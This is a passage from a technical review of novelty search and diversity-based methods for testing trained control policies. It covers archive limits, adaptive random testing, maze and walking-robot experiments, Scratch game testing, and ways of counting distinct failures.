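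The packing estimate doesn't fit the definition, however. By definition, packing depends on the *minimum* distance between two members, and the largest possible ε is half that distance. Wiegand describes the estimate as half the *maximum* distance and says it starts small and grows with the archive. Half the minimum can't grow this way, because adding a point never increases the minimum. It also can't overtake an accurate cover estimate, because the midpoint between the two closest members is at least half the minimum from every member. Half the maximum measures how wide the archive is, and only a point outside the explored region can increase it. A rise in this estimate would therefore mean that the search was still expanding, which is the opposite of Wiegand's reading.

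The cover estimate also conflicts with the stated settings. Wiegand describes it as the largest distance from random points in a box to the nearest archive member, and the settings make that box 100 units wide in all five dimensions. For the search with two parents and eight children per generation, the plot's axis runs only to about 1.25 units, but that search produced at most 4,000 candidates, far too few to come that close to every point in the box. The plot must use a different scale or calculation. These problems make the experiment weak evidence that novelty search converges, but they don't affect the definitions or the argument for k = 1.

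The two accounts are compatible. If the episodes are spread uniformly and the archive keeps only those that score above a threshold, the archive will approach a cover and, with k = 1, a net. Bowman and Grindrod object to the uniform-sampling account, arguing that a search with a memory should do better than random sampling. However, they describe it as a claim about parameter space, while Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx make the claim about behaviour space.

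### A limit on the size of the archive

The archive threshold also limits how many cases the archive can hold. The argument for this is separate from Wiegand's and applies when the threshold t stays fixed, cases enter one at a time, and the score compares each case only with the archive.

An entrant can have at most k − 1 earlier members within distance t. If it had k of them, its k nearest neighbours would all be within t, their average distance could not exceed t, and the case would not enter. Now sort the members into k groups in order of arrival, putting each new member into a group that contains none of the earlier members within t of it. There is always such a group, because at most k − 1 groups are ruled out. Any two members of the same group are then more than t apart. If the space has room for at most P points that are all more than t apart, each group holds at most P members, so

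archive size ≤ k × P

If the behaviour space is a square with sides of length 1 and t = 0.1, discs of radius 0.05 around points more than 0.1 apart don't overlap, and they all fit inside a square with sides of 1.1. Dividing the areas gives P ≤ 154, so the archive can hold at most 462 cases with k = 3 and 2,310 with k = 15. With the threshold of 0.005 that Mazouni and colleagues chose for the lander, the same square would have room for up to about 51,000 separated points, so a budget of 5,000 episodes might never come near the limit.

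The archive has no size limit if the behaviour space is unbounded, or if the search also admits cases at random or adds a fixed number per generation. Where there is a limit, lowering the threshold raises it. Once the archive reaches its limit, it no longer records where new episodes fall in the behaviour space, so only the current population can still change the scores. The experiment with frozen comparison cases suggests that this could weaken the pressure towards uniform sampling, though Doncieux and colleagues also froze the population's contribution.

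### How much even spacing can gain

Software testers studied evenly spaced tests before anyone applied novelty search to policies. In *Adaptive Random Testing*, Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) start from the observation that failing inputs often lie together in blocks or strips. If a test has passed, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be somewhere else. Their algorithm draws ten random candidates, measures each one's distance to the nearest test already run, and runs the candidate with the largest distance. This is close to a novelty score with k = 1, computed on inputs.

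Adaptive random testing needed fewer tests on average than random testing to reach the first failure in each of 12 small numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors. It needed 34% to 52% fewer tests in nine programs, 11% fewer in one, and under 2% fewer in the other two, where the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Later variants achieved similar savings, and Chen and Merkel (2008) showed why in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Random Testing: the ART of Test Case Diversity*, report that if a tester knows the failing region's size, shape and orientation but not its location, the best strategy is a regular grid of tests, and no strategy can reduce the expected number of tests by more than half.

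If the region fills a share θ of the inputs, each test hits it in a share θ of the region's possible positions. After n tests, the chance of having missed it is therefore at least 1 − nθ, with equality only if no two tests could hit the region in the same position. Adding these minimum chances from n = 0 gives a minimum expected wait of about 1/(2θ), half the 1/θ expected from random testing. For the lander policy that failed on 164 of 100,000 pushes, that is about 305 tests instead of 610. Lin and colleagues' method needed fewer because it starts with the pushes that seem hardest, which amounts to guessing where the region is.

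Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness*, argue that even this gain is mostly unavailable in practice. They used nearly ten trillion test cases and 3,727 mutated programs, which contain small artificial errors. When they included the time spent calculating distances, adaptive random testing was highly inefficient even on trivial problems. In a program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even when they ignored the extra time and used a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. They also criticise earlier studies for relying on simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates.

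Bertrand Meyer, whose group had extended the method to object-oriented programs, replied in a blog post, *Testing insights* (2011). Meyer concedes that total time matters more than the number of tests. The group's version usually needed fewer tests than random testing, but took 1.6 times as long to find the first fault. Meyer objects to the artificial errors, however, because inserting them tends to produce typing mistakes rather than the logical errors that programmers make.

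The objection about time is much weaker for trained policies. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) shows that random testing beats a more systematic method on average if the systematic method takes too long per test. If even spacing halves the number of tests, it saves time as long as choosing a test takes less time than running it. Choosing a test can take longer than running a simple program, but it takes almost no time compared with a ten-second simulation. However, Arcuri and Briand's finding about small, fixed numbers of tests doesn't depend on calculation time.

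Chen and Merkel's limit doesn't apply directly to novelty search, because it compares even spacing with random sampling in the same space, whereas novelty search spreads its cases over behaviours and random testing spreads them over inputs. In the example where failures occupy 2% of inputs and 20% of behaviour space, random testing needs 50 episodes on average to find the first failure, and uniform behaviour sampling needs five, which is 90% fewer. If the shares were reversed, novelty search would need ten times as many episodes as random testing.

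The limit also assumes that passing tests show only where the failures are not, but an episode's behaviour can also hint at where they are. If pushes near the failing region cause unusually fast but safe landings, novelty search will breed from those pushes and may reach the region sooner than any grid would. If the landings just outside the region look ordinary, they don't guide the search towards it.

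### Curved behaviour spaces

The feedback loop behind uniform sampling depends on the distance measure, and straight-line distance can distort it. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* demonstrates this with a space where all possible behaviours lie on a spiral. Two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Points on the crowded inner turns therefore seem less novel than points at the outer edge, even if the search has hardly visited the inner turns.

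Mutation can add a second bias. If the number that mutates is the angle along the spiral, the same change in angle moves a point further on an outer turn than on an inner one, so mutation favours the outside as well. The experiments ran novelty search without an archive for 1,000 generations, 20 times for each combination of distance measure and type of mutation. The search covered the whole spiral only when it both measured distance along the curve and used unbiased mutation.

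An unlimited archive solved the problem without either correction. It helped by making the search return to old behaviours, which archives are usually said to prevent. The population first moved outwards and filled the outer turns with archive entries, which lowered the scores there until the inner turns scored higher. The population then moved inwards, and these swings became smaller over time. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 entries failed because they were too small to cause a complete return. The search succeeded consistently only when the archive could hold more than 1,000 entries.

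A tester with a budget of 5,000 episodes can avoid this failure by archiving every case. The lander's behaviour space may well be curved, since a trained policy probably can't combine every landing place with every landing speed. A spiral is an extreme example, though, because it has only one route between any two points. In a space with more dimensions, the search can usually find another route.

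### Descriptors with many numbers

Nearest-neighbour distances become less informative as descriptors get longer. Salehi and colleagues cite the result that, for many distributions, the ratio between the distances to the nearest and furthest points approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per dimension, and when there are many independent terms, the large and small ones tend to balance out. Two random points in a square with sides of 1 are 0.52 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a 30-dimensional cube with the same sides, the average is 2.2 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Every candidate then has a similar novelty score, and small chance differences decide the ranking.

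This calculation assumes that the numbers are independent, but the 30 numbers that Lehman and Stanley recorded for a walking robot were not, because a robot's position in one second largely determines where it can be in the next. Such descriptors vary in fewer ways than their length suggests, so the distances between them remain more informative.

Covering the space also gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. Ten intervals per axis make 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. Bowman and Grindrod grew archives by mutating random members and accepting each new point that was far enough from all the others. In two dimensions, the non-overlapping balls around the members filled 43% of the space, compared with 91% for the densest possible arrangement. In six dimensions, they filled 0.5%, compared with 37%.

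Salehi and colleagues tested a four-legged robot in a maze, using a descriptor of 32 numbers that recorded 16 positions along its path. With archives limited to 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 entries, the novelty of earlier populations first fell and then rose again, so the search could reward behaviour it had already found. Larger archives reduced this effect, but the sizes of the differences are uncertain because each setting was run only three times.

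Their alternative estimates novelty without an archive or nearest neighbours. Two neural networks each turn a descriptor into a list of numbers. The first has fixed random weights, and the second trains on the descriptors seen so far to reproduce the first one's output. The novelty score is the difference between the two outputs, which should be small for familiar behaviour and large for behaviour the second network has not trained on. In the walking-robot task, the method took about a quarter of the computing time of an archive with 6,000 entries, and behaviour seen earlier regained less of its novelty.

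In a simple maze with two-number descriptors, both methods eventually covered the whole space, and the archive did so slightly faster. Testers who use two-number descriptors therefore have little reason to switch, especially when running the episodes takes most of the time. The networks might be more useful with the 47 joint positions and velocities of the simulated humanoid, but testers would have to trust a score that doesn't correspond to any distance between behaviours.

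## Experiments in which novelty search evolves the controller or the game player

The reputation of novelty search comes from two robot tasks, maze navigation and walking, which Lehman and Stanley reported most fully in 2011. In both, they used an algorithm called NEAT to evolve neural networks that could grow, keeping its settings the same and changing only the score.

### Two mazes and a walking robot

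The maze robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that show roughly where the goal lies. Its network turns these readings into steering and speed. A run succeeds if at least one robot finishes within five units of the goal.

The objective-driven version scored each robot by the straight-line distance from its final position to the goal, ignoring walls. Novelty search used the final position as the behaviour descriptor, with k = 15 and an archive threshold that started at 6.0. A third version chose parents at random. Each version ran 40 times per maze, with a population of 250 and at most 250,000 evaluations per run.

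Both mazes have dead ends that bring the robot close to the goal. In the medium maze, novelty search and objective-based search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average and objective-based search took 56,334. Random selection, which chooses parents at random, succeeded in 21 runs. In the hard maze, the robot has to pass through areas much further from the goal before reaching it. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, after 35,109 evaluations on average. Objective-based search did no better than random selection. It succeeded in three runs (a later passage in the same paper gives four), and random selection succeeded in four.

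The second task was to make a two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. The only input to its network is whether each foot touches the ground. Objective-based search rewarded the squared distance travelled, while novelty search used the 30-number record of positions described earlier, again with k = 15. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for objective-based search. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. More than 40% of the objective-based runs converged on robots that took fewer than four steps. A robot that lunges forward and falls over travels farther than one that begins to step rhythmically but falls sooner.

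### How much depends on deception

Lehman and Stanley chose tasks in which they expected the objective to mislead the search, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) gives a better idea of how far the advantage extends. It repeats the experiments in both mazes and adds two harder mazes, with 100 runs in each. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 93 runs and the two new ones in 85 and 48. Objective-based search never solved either new maze.

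They then generated 60 mazes by dividing a square at random with walls that each had one gap, and ran each method 50 times per maze. Novelty search succeeded more often than objective-based search in 40% of the mazes and less often in 15%, and the two tied in the rest. It needed about 10% fewer evaluations on average, compared with two-thirds fewer in Lehman and Stanley's medium maze. Most of the large gap between the methods therefore comes from mazes that people designed to trap objective-based search.

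Novelty search was not the best method in these experiments either. Gravina and colleagues' own method predicts where the next generation of robots will end up and rewards those that end up elsewhere. It succeeded in 99 runs on one new maze and 67 on the other.

Lehman and Stanley also varied their own hard-maze experiment. The table shows how novelty search did.

| Change to the hard-maze experiment | Runs that solved it | Average evaluations |
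|---|---|---|
| None | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Archive limited to 250 cases | 40 of 40 | 38,324 |
| Final position rounded to a 4 × 4 grid | All 40, counting restarts | 117,107 |
| Distance to the goal as the descriptor | 11 of 40 | Not given |
| Two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | Not given |

If two of the maze's outer walls are removed, a robot can earn novelty indefinitely by wandering off in slightly different directions, without learning anything about the maze. Searching by the objective did no better, succeeding in two of 100 runs. The lander can't do this because an episode ends when it leaves the field of view.

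If the descriptor is the distance to the goal, two robots that are equally far from it look identical, even in opposite corners. Using total reward instead carries the same risk, since a crash and a slow landing that uses a lot of fuel can earn similar totals.

### Which behaviours a descriptor should merge

Rounding positions to a grid did far less harm than using distance to the goal, although both discard information. To explain this, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) argue in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* that a descriptor should merge two controllers if their descendants have similar prospects and keep them apart otherwise.

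To define prospects, they start with the probability that controller x has descendant y after K generations of mutation:

D₀(x, y) = 1 if x = y, and 0 otherwise

D_K(x, y) = Σ_z D_{K−1}(x, z) · P(z → y)

Here P(z → y) is the probability that mutating z gives y. Summing D_K(x, y) over every y with fitness f gives the probability that x has a descendant with fitness f after K generations. Two controllers have the same prospects if these probabilities are equal for every K and f.

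Nobody can calculate a candidate's prospects of reaching the goal for a real robot, so Kistemaker and Whiteson used a grid of 100 by 100 squares. A candidate starts at (0, 0), each mutation moves it by up to three squares along each axis, and the goal is (99, 99). Points such as (20, 70) and (70, 20) mirror each other across the diagonal from start to goal, so they have the same prospects. Novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average when the descriptor was the plain coordinates, and 27,427 when mirror-image points shared a descriptor.

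Folding the grid along the other diagonal makes the behaviour space just as small, but gives the goal the same descriptor as the starting point. Only 6 of 70 runs reached the goal within two million evaluations. A lander descriptor that gives near-crashes the same values as ordinary landings would create the same problem, because near-crashes would not score as novel.

Including irrelevant numbers in the descriptor also hurt performance. When each candidate carried three extra points that had no bearing on the goal, and the descriptor included them all, 29 of 70 runs failed.

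This conflicts with Lehman and Stanley's finding on long descriptors. They recorded the maze robot's position 200 times per episode, giving 400 numbers, and saw no significant loss of performance in the hard maze. They attributed this to NEAT, which tries small networks with simple behaviour first. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared one recorded position with eight and found another possible reason. In the hard maze, the earlier positions correlated strongly with the last one, so the extra numbers added little information. In the medium maze, the correlation was weaker and the search was faster with the final position alone.

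A third maze, with many narrow corridors, did not fit the pattern. Its correlation was 0.55, only slightly higher than in the medium maze, but using the final position alone made the search much slower. Many robots took different routes but got stuck in the corridors at nearly identical final positions. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that a robot's route affected what its descendants could do. They conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem.

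Their advice on rounding also seems to differ from Lehman and Stanley's. In the 100 by 100 grid, merging neighbouring squares never helped, and it hurt once the merged cells were wider than a typical mutation, because the search moved at random inside each cell. Lehman and Stanley's maze search still worked on all but the coarsest grids. The two results are compatible if a single mutation to a network can move the robot's final position far across the maze, which seems likely.

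### The number of neighbours and the make-up of the archive

Gomes and colleagues varied k and the archive together in six mazes. They tried six values of k from 1 to 199, where k = 199 includes every other individual in a population of 200. They ran each combination 30 times per maze and recorded how often runs solved the maze and how evenly the final positions of all the robots in a run covered 100 equal regions.

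| Archive | Values of k with the highest success rates |
|---|---|
| None | 5 to 15 |
| The six most novel robots of each generation | 15 to 100 |
| Six random robots from each generation | 5 to 100 |

The usual k = 15 was either the best value or statistically indistinguishable from the best with every archive. Gravina and colleagues tested values from 5 to 30 and also chose 15 for three of their mazes, but 10 for the hardest. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025), which uses a nearest-neighbour score in a quality-diversity algorithm, reports no significant effect of k among the values it tried. A tester would probably gain more from improving the descriptor than from tuning k.

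The advice conflicts most about the archive. Gomes and colleagues found that choosing cases for the archive at random, rather than for their novelty as Lehman and Stanley did in 2011, gave the highest success rates and covered the maze more evenly at every value of k. Their novelty-based archive took a fixed number of cases per generation, so they did not test a novelty threshold directly.

They also found that a search did not need an archive if k was small. With k = 5 and no archive, the success rate did not differ significantly from the best result with either archive. However, the comparison with the random archive gave p = 0.09, so there may still be a real difference.

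Removing the archive and averaging over the whole population was the worst combination. Mouret and Doncieux (2012) study this kind of diversity score in *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*. As Gomes and colleagues point out, earlier researchers always paired the score with an objective, so its failure when used alone doesn't count against using the two together.

The results also conflict on archive size. Limiting the archive to 250 cases did not hurt Lehman and Stanley's search, but the spiral experiments in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* needed more than 1,000. The two studies measured success differently. A maze run succeeds as soon as one robot arrives, even if the archive no longer holds cases from half the maze, whereas the spiral search had to cover the whole space. Testing for every kind of failure is more like the spiral search.

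### Combining novelty with the objective

Gomes and colleagues compared pure novelty search with several ways of combining novelty with distance to the goal. The two best were an equally weighted average of the two scores and NSGA-II, an algorithm that treats the scores as separate objectives and favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both. Both methods solved the mazes significantly more often than novelty or distance alone. NSGA-II also explored almost as evenly as pure novelty search. Giving novelty three-quarters of the weight brought little benefit over using novelty alone.

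A different combination gave a score of zero to the half of the population furthest from the goal and ranked the rest by novelty. It did better than pure novelty search in the less deceptive mazes and worse in the highly deceptive ones, where it discarded robots that were on the right path.

Mouret's earlier replication of the maze experiment, which Lehman and Stanley describe, got a different result. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, and adding the objective made them more exact. Mouret used the original maze task, while Gomes and colleagues averaged over six mazes. Some of the six were hardly deceptive, and an objective can still help in such mazes even if it is useless in a deceptive one.

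Gomes and colleagues also varied the mutation rate. Higher rates made novelty search explore less evenly, with correlations of −0.96 and −0.88 in the two evolutionary algorithms they tried, although larger or more frequent changes might seem likely to help a search for difference. This fits the earlier point that offspring should behave somewhat like their parents.

### Evolving game players as tests

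Software testing has also used novelty search to evolve game players. Neatest tests games written in Scratch, a programming language for young learners. It uses NEAT to evolve neural networks that test a game by playing it, which executes the game's code.

Neatest picks a program statement that no test has executed yet and scores each network by how close its play came to executing that statement. For example, if the statement runs when the player touches an orange portal, the score depends on the player's distance to the portal. A network counts as a test for a statement only if its play executes the statement in ten randomised runs of the game.

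Feldmeier and Fraser (2024), in *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty*, added a novelty score to this tool. They described behaviour by the final state of the game, including the position, direction and size of every visible figure and the values of numeric variables. They used k = 15 and archived each case with a probability of 0.1, regardless of its novelty. They used novelty only to break ties between networks with equal objective scores.

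They tested two games in which they expected the objective to work poorly. In *CreateYourWorld*, a wall stands between the player and the portal, so the player must first move away from the portal. In *PokéClicker*, the player moves through menus, and the program checks the menu names as text, so the objective can't measure progress. Each version of Neatest ran ten times per game, for ten hours each time.

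| Game | Average coverage, objective only | Average coverage with novelty as tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| *CreateYourWorld* | 79.52% | 82.73% |
| *PokéClicker* | 45.79% | 47.99% |

Coverage is the share of the program's blocks that the tests executed. The gain in *CreateYourWorld* was statistically significant (p < 0.01). All ten runs with novelty reached the next level, compared with seven without it, but that difference on its own could easily be chance in so few runs. In *PokéClicker*, the original version levelled off after about an hour, while the version with novelty made a large jump after five or six hours. Feldmeier and Fraser think that by then the archive held enough common behaviours to push the search towards unusual ones.

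The *PokéClicker* result is easy to explain because most networks there had the same objective score, so selection between them depended on novelty. The *CreateYourWorld* result is more puzzling. Novelty was only a tiebreaker, so it could never give a network with a worse objective score an advantage, and it could not directly reward moving away from the portal. It may have helped by determining which players were selected among those that got equally close before the wall stopped them.

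Feldmeier and Fraser did not run novelty search alone, so their results don't show whether it would have beaten objective-based search. They also measured coverage, not defects, and note that just starting a Scratch game can already execute much of its code. Feldmeier, Schmelz and Fraser (2025) later pursued many objectives at once in *Many-Objective Neuroevolution for Testing Games*, and found that this raised average coverage on 20 Scratch programs and significantly shortened the search.

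### What carries over to testing a fixed policy

In all these robot experiments, success is rare and one success is enough. Random selection evaluated up to 250,000 networks per run in the hard maze and still found no solution in 36 of 40 runs. Under random pushes, the lander that Lin and colleagues trained crashes about once in 610 episodes. Random testing is therefore a much stronger baseline for a tester than random selection was for Lehman and Stanley, and finding a first failure is often not the difficult part of testing.

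A count of successful runs also doesn't measure how well a search keeps finding failures after the first. Two of Gomes and colleagues' other measurements come closer to measuring this. One is how evenly all the robots in a run covered the maze, which corresponds to how widely a tester's episodes spread over behaviours. Pure novelty search did well on this measurement, especially with a random archive.

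The other measurement is the share of all evaluated robots that solved the maze, which corresponds to the share of test episodes that fail. NSGA-II produced considerably more robots that solved the maze than pure novelty search did. This suggests that a tester who wants as many failures as possible should add an objective, provided that the objective tracks failure the way distance to the goal tracks success in a maze with few traps. If the tester wants different kinds of failure, the loss of evenness matters more, although it was slight with NSGA-II.

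How often a novelty tiebreaker would apply depends on the task. In Cart Pole, all passing episodes earn the same reward, so novelty would decide every comparison until the first failure appeared. After that, the search would favour failures because they earn lower reward. In Lunar Lander, two episodes almost never earn the same reward, so the tiebreaker would rarely apply, and the tester would have to average the reward and novelty scores or use a method such as NSGA-II.

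Kistemaker and Whiteson's advice applies here with one change. The tester should merge situations whose mutated versions are about equally likely to fail. For two-number pushes, the tester could estimate this likelihood by running many small variations of each push, but that would use up the episodes the search is supposed to save. A check that needs fewer episodes is to run a first random batch and measure how strongly the candidate descriptor's numbers correlate. A number that varies independently of the others belongs in the descriptor only if it has a plausible connection with failure.

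## How studies count distinct failures

To count distinct failures, researchers compare test inputs or episodes and treat a large difference as a sign of a different cause. They measure this difference in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two testing methods ranks higher.

### Counts, cells and distances

The raw failure count is the number of different test inputs on which the policy fails. If the simulator is deterministic, one episode per input is enough to tell whether the policy fails. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) also used two nondeterministic simulators, where they ran each input ten times and counted it as a failure if the policy failed in more than half of the runs.

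Mazouni and colleagues also divide the space of two-number behaviour descriptors into a 50 × 50 grid and count the cells that contain at least one failure. Any number of crashes in the same cell count as one, but two nearly identical crashes count as two if a cell border separates them. The measure also misses differences between failures that the descriptor doesn't record, and it favours MAP-Elites, which is designed to fill the cells of that same grid.

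Their distance between final states, described earlier, doesn't depend on the descriptor. They score a suite of failures by averaging each failure's distance to its three nearest neighbours in the suite. The score's scale depends on what the policy observes, so they report it relative to random testing.

### Clusters of traces

Other studies compare whole traces, such as a car's position at every step. Biagiola and Tonella group the traces of failing episodes with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each trace to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the average of its traces. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) apply principal component analysis before clustering, which replaces the many numbers in a trace with a few that capture most of the variation. They call each cluster that a method reaches a unique failure.

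In k-means, k is the number of clusters, whereas in the novelty score it is the number of nearest neighbours whose distances are averaged.

Both groups choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are compact and far apart. They accept a larger number of clusters only if it improves the best score so far by at least 20%. This guards against splitting clusters because of noise, but it also favours very few clusters. If a two-cluster split scores above 0.83, no larger number can be accepted, because its score would have to exceed 1. In Biagiola and Tonella's parking task, random testing found about one failure per run and still reached 55% of the clusters of failing inputs, so there can only have been about two clusters.

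Xu and colleagues repeat the clustering for every k from 2 to 40 and compare how many clusters each method reaches at each k. A method's lead is more convincing if it holds at almost every k than if it holds at only one.

Episodes differ in length, so all three groups pad the shorter traces with zeros. In the parking task, zero is the centre of the car park, so a car that crashes early appears to spend the rest of the episode there. Two similar crashes at different times can therefore look far apart.

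Counting the clusters a method reaches ignores how many failures lie in each, and entropy takes this into account. If ηᵢ is the share of a method's failures that lie in cluster i, and there are k* clusters, then

H = −Σᵢ ηᵢ log₂ ηᵢ

and dividing H by log₂ k* gives a value between 0 and 1. (The formula in Biagiola and Tonella's paper lacks the minus sign.) The value is 0 if all the failures are in one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly over all of them.

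To exclude replays of known failures, Xu and colleagues count only failures that are absent from the training log, which records the episodes the agent played while learning. They treat two situations as the same if all their numbers match after rounding to four decimal places. A change of 0.001 in one number is therefore enough to make a failure count as new, so they also cluster the remaining failures.

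### Three test suites compared

Suppose suite A contains ten lander crashes in one cell of the behaviour grid, and suite B contains four crashes in four different cells. Suite C contains the four crashes from B and six more in one of B's cells. For simplicity, each cell is also one trace cluster, and all the crashes in a cell end at the same point on the ground. The four points are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the crowded cells of A and C are both at 0. The training log lists only the four pushes in B.

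| Measure | Suite A | Suite B | Suite C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw failure count | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Grid cells containing a failure | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average distance to three nearest final states | 0 | 1.67 | 0.43 |
| Trace clusters reached | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy, scaled to 0–1 | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Failures absent from the training log | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A has a higher raw count than B but covers fewer cells. C contains every crash in B plus others, but it scores lower on both entropy and distance because the extra crashes are close together. Finding more failures can therefore lower a search's diversity score. Entropy and distance describe how evenly the failures are spread, and they are hard to interpret without a count.

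The same reversal happens in real experiments. In Biagiola and Tonella's parking task, a genetic search found 27 failures per run with an input entropy of 2%, while a hill climber, which improves one situation at a time, found 13 with an entropy of 93%.

### Whether diverse tests find more faults

All these measures are useful only if different-looking failures tend to have different causes. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues examined this for image classifiers in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. They used an existing image-recognition network to extract features from each misclassified image, added the correct and predicted labels, clustered the results, and treated each cluster as one fault.

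To check the clusters, they took the ten largest for each of two networks and retrained the network on its original data plus 85% of one cluster at a time. They tested it on the remaining 15%, all of which the original network had got wrong. The retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of these images correctly on average, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. Failures in a cluster therefore seem to share a cause to some extent. The improvement in other clusters may come from related faults, or from retraining itself, which changes which images a network gets wrong.

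They then measured whether more diverse sets of images revealed more faults. Their best measure was geometric diversity,

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

where V has one row of features for each image in the set S. This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span, and two nearly identical images make that shape almost flat. They drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes and compared each set's diversity with the number of fault clusters it reached. In four of the six combinations of network and image collection, the rank correlations lay between 0.25 and 0.39. Diversity thus accounts for at most about 15% of the variation in the rankings.

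Part of this weak correlation could arise because the diversity measure and the fault clusters use the same image features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this by clustering all the test images, including correctly classified ones. The number of these clusters in a set had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults, which makes this explanation less likely.

A second result is harder to reconcile with the correlation. In preliminary experiments, for which the study gives no figures, diversity did not correlate with the share of images that the network misclassified. But a random set of 100 images contains only about 17 mistakes for one of the study's networks, and that network has 187 fault clusters. Unless the clusters are very unequal in size, most mistakes would fall into different clusters, so the number of mistakes and the number of clusters they cover would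 be nearly the same.

Programs allow a more direct test, because researchers can insert the faults themselves. *FaultLens* (2026) describes a way to choose tests for automatically generated programs, and evaluates it by withholding a whole family of faults during selection. With a budget of 32 tests, coverage of the withheld families averaged 84.6% without a diversity term and 94.9% with one. In each of the eleven families reported separately, coverage was at least as high with the diversity term as without it. The paper still recommends adding faults from real incidents, because diversity does not replace them.

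None of these agent-testing studies checks its clusters by retraining on one cluster at a time or by inserting known faults. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters "remain proxies for distinct faults and root causes". For policies, then, it is a plausible assumption that diverse failures reflect distinct faults, supported by weak evidence from classifiers and somewhat better evidence from programs.

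### Failures that reveal no fault

Some failures don't come from a fault in the agent. If another car already occupies the target parking space, no policy can park there. Low reward and high predicted failure probability both steer a search towards such impossible situations. Diversity measures don't filter these out, because impossible situations can differ as much as genuine failures do.

The simplest remedy is to restrict the test inputs. Biagiola and Tonella do not allow a parked car in the target space or a starting position too close to other cars. Mazouni and colleagues use a walker task whose obstacles are far enough apart for an ideal policy to get past them all. Such rules require someone who knows the task well, and they may exclude difficult situations that a good policy could handle.

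Another remedy is to compare a situation with an easier version of itself. Mazouni and colleagues describe work by Eniser and colleagues, who look for cases where a policy succeeds in the original situation but fails in the easier one. A walker that crosses a pit but falls when flat ground replaces the pit has made an avoidable mistake. This method doesn't need a better policy for comparison, but the tester has to know which changes make the task easier. It also misses avoidable failures when the policy fails the harder version too.

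### Judging situations with several policies

Betten and colleagues use other policies as the evidence. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, runs every candidate situation with a set of m trained policies and gives it the score

difficulty(x, Π) = I(x, Π) · (1/m) Σⱼ₌₁ᵐ O(x, πⱼ)

Here O is the test oracle's verdict (1 for a failure), and I is 1 if at least one policy in the set Π passes and 0 otherwise. With 15 policies, a situation that three of them fail scores 0.2, and one that 14 fail scores 0.93. A situation that all 15 fail scores 0, because there is no evidence that it can be solved.

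The method also sorts situations into a grid and keeps the most difficult one in each cell. One axis measures how much the policies' observations differ, and the other measures how confident the policies are in their choice of action. Neither axis requires a task-specific descriptor.

They tested the method on small versions of four Atari games: Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained more than 100 policies per game and assigned the best alternately to a selection set and an evaluation set. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps. One batch of candidates came from a genetic algorithm that used the difficulty score, and another from MDPFuzz, which looked for failures of a single policy.

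The comparison tests were solvable situations in which one particular policy failed. In every game, tests chosen with 15 policies caused more of the 20 evaluation policies to fail than the comparison tests did. The average failure rate was 6 to 23 percentage points higher with candidates from the genetic algorithm, and 5 to 17 points higher with those from MDPFuzz. Using more policies made the tests harder, but with diminishing returns, while the computation required grew in proportion to the number of policies.

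The results also suggest how much a raw failure count can overstate the number of avoidable failures. In Seaquest, about 89% of the situations that MDPFuzz returned were solvable by at least one policy, compared with only 38% in Space Invaders. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest are unsolvable, because their policies were strong.

The study compared the grid with simply keeping the 2,500 most difficult situations. In Space Invaders, the grid's tests led to about 31 distinct observations each, compared with 2.3 for tests chosen by difficulty alone. The grid's tests also led to about 50% more distinct observations in Asterix and Seaquest, but slightly fewer in Breakout.

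If any policy passes a situation, that situation is solvable, at least for the ten steps of the test. A situation that every policy fails may still be solvable, because all the policies learned with the same algorithm and reward and may share a weakness. The method would discard the situations that expose such a weakness. A tester examining one policy could set these cases aside for inspection instead of deleting them.

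### Retraining on the failures found

Further training can also show that a situation is solvable and that the agent's failure was therefore avoidable. Biagiola and Tonella resumed training their three agents on all the failing situations each search method had found, and every agent learned to pass them.

This is weaker evidence that the policies were repaired, because the agents practised on the same situations that they then passed. They might still fail in similar situations or do worse elsewhere. Biagiola and Tonella were checking whether the situations could be solved, and they did not compare retraining on diverse failures with retraining on failures that resemble each other.

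Aghababaeyan and colleagues' retraining results give some reason to expect diversity to help. Training on one cluster fixed about two-thirds of the held-out images in that cluster but less than a third in the others, so training on failures from many clusters might fix more. But if the number of training examples is fixed, covering more clusters leaves fewer examples of each.

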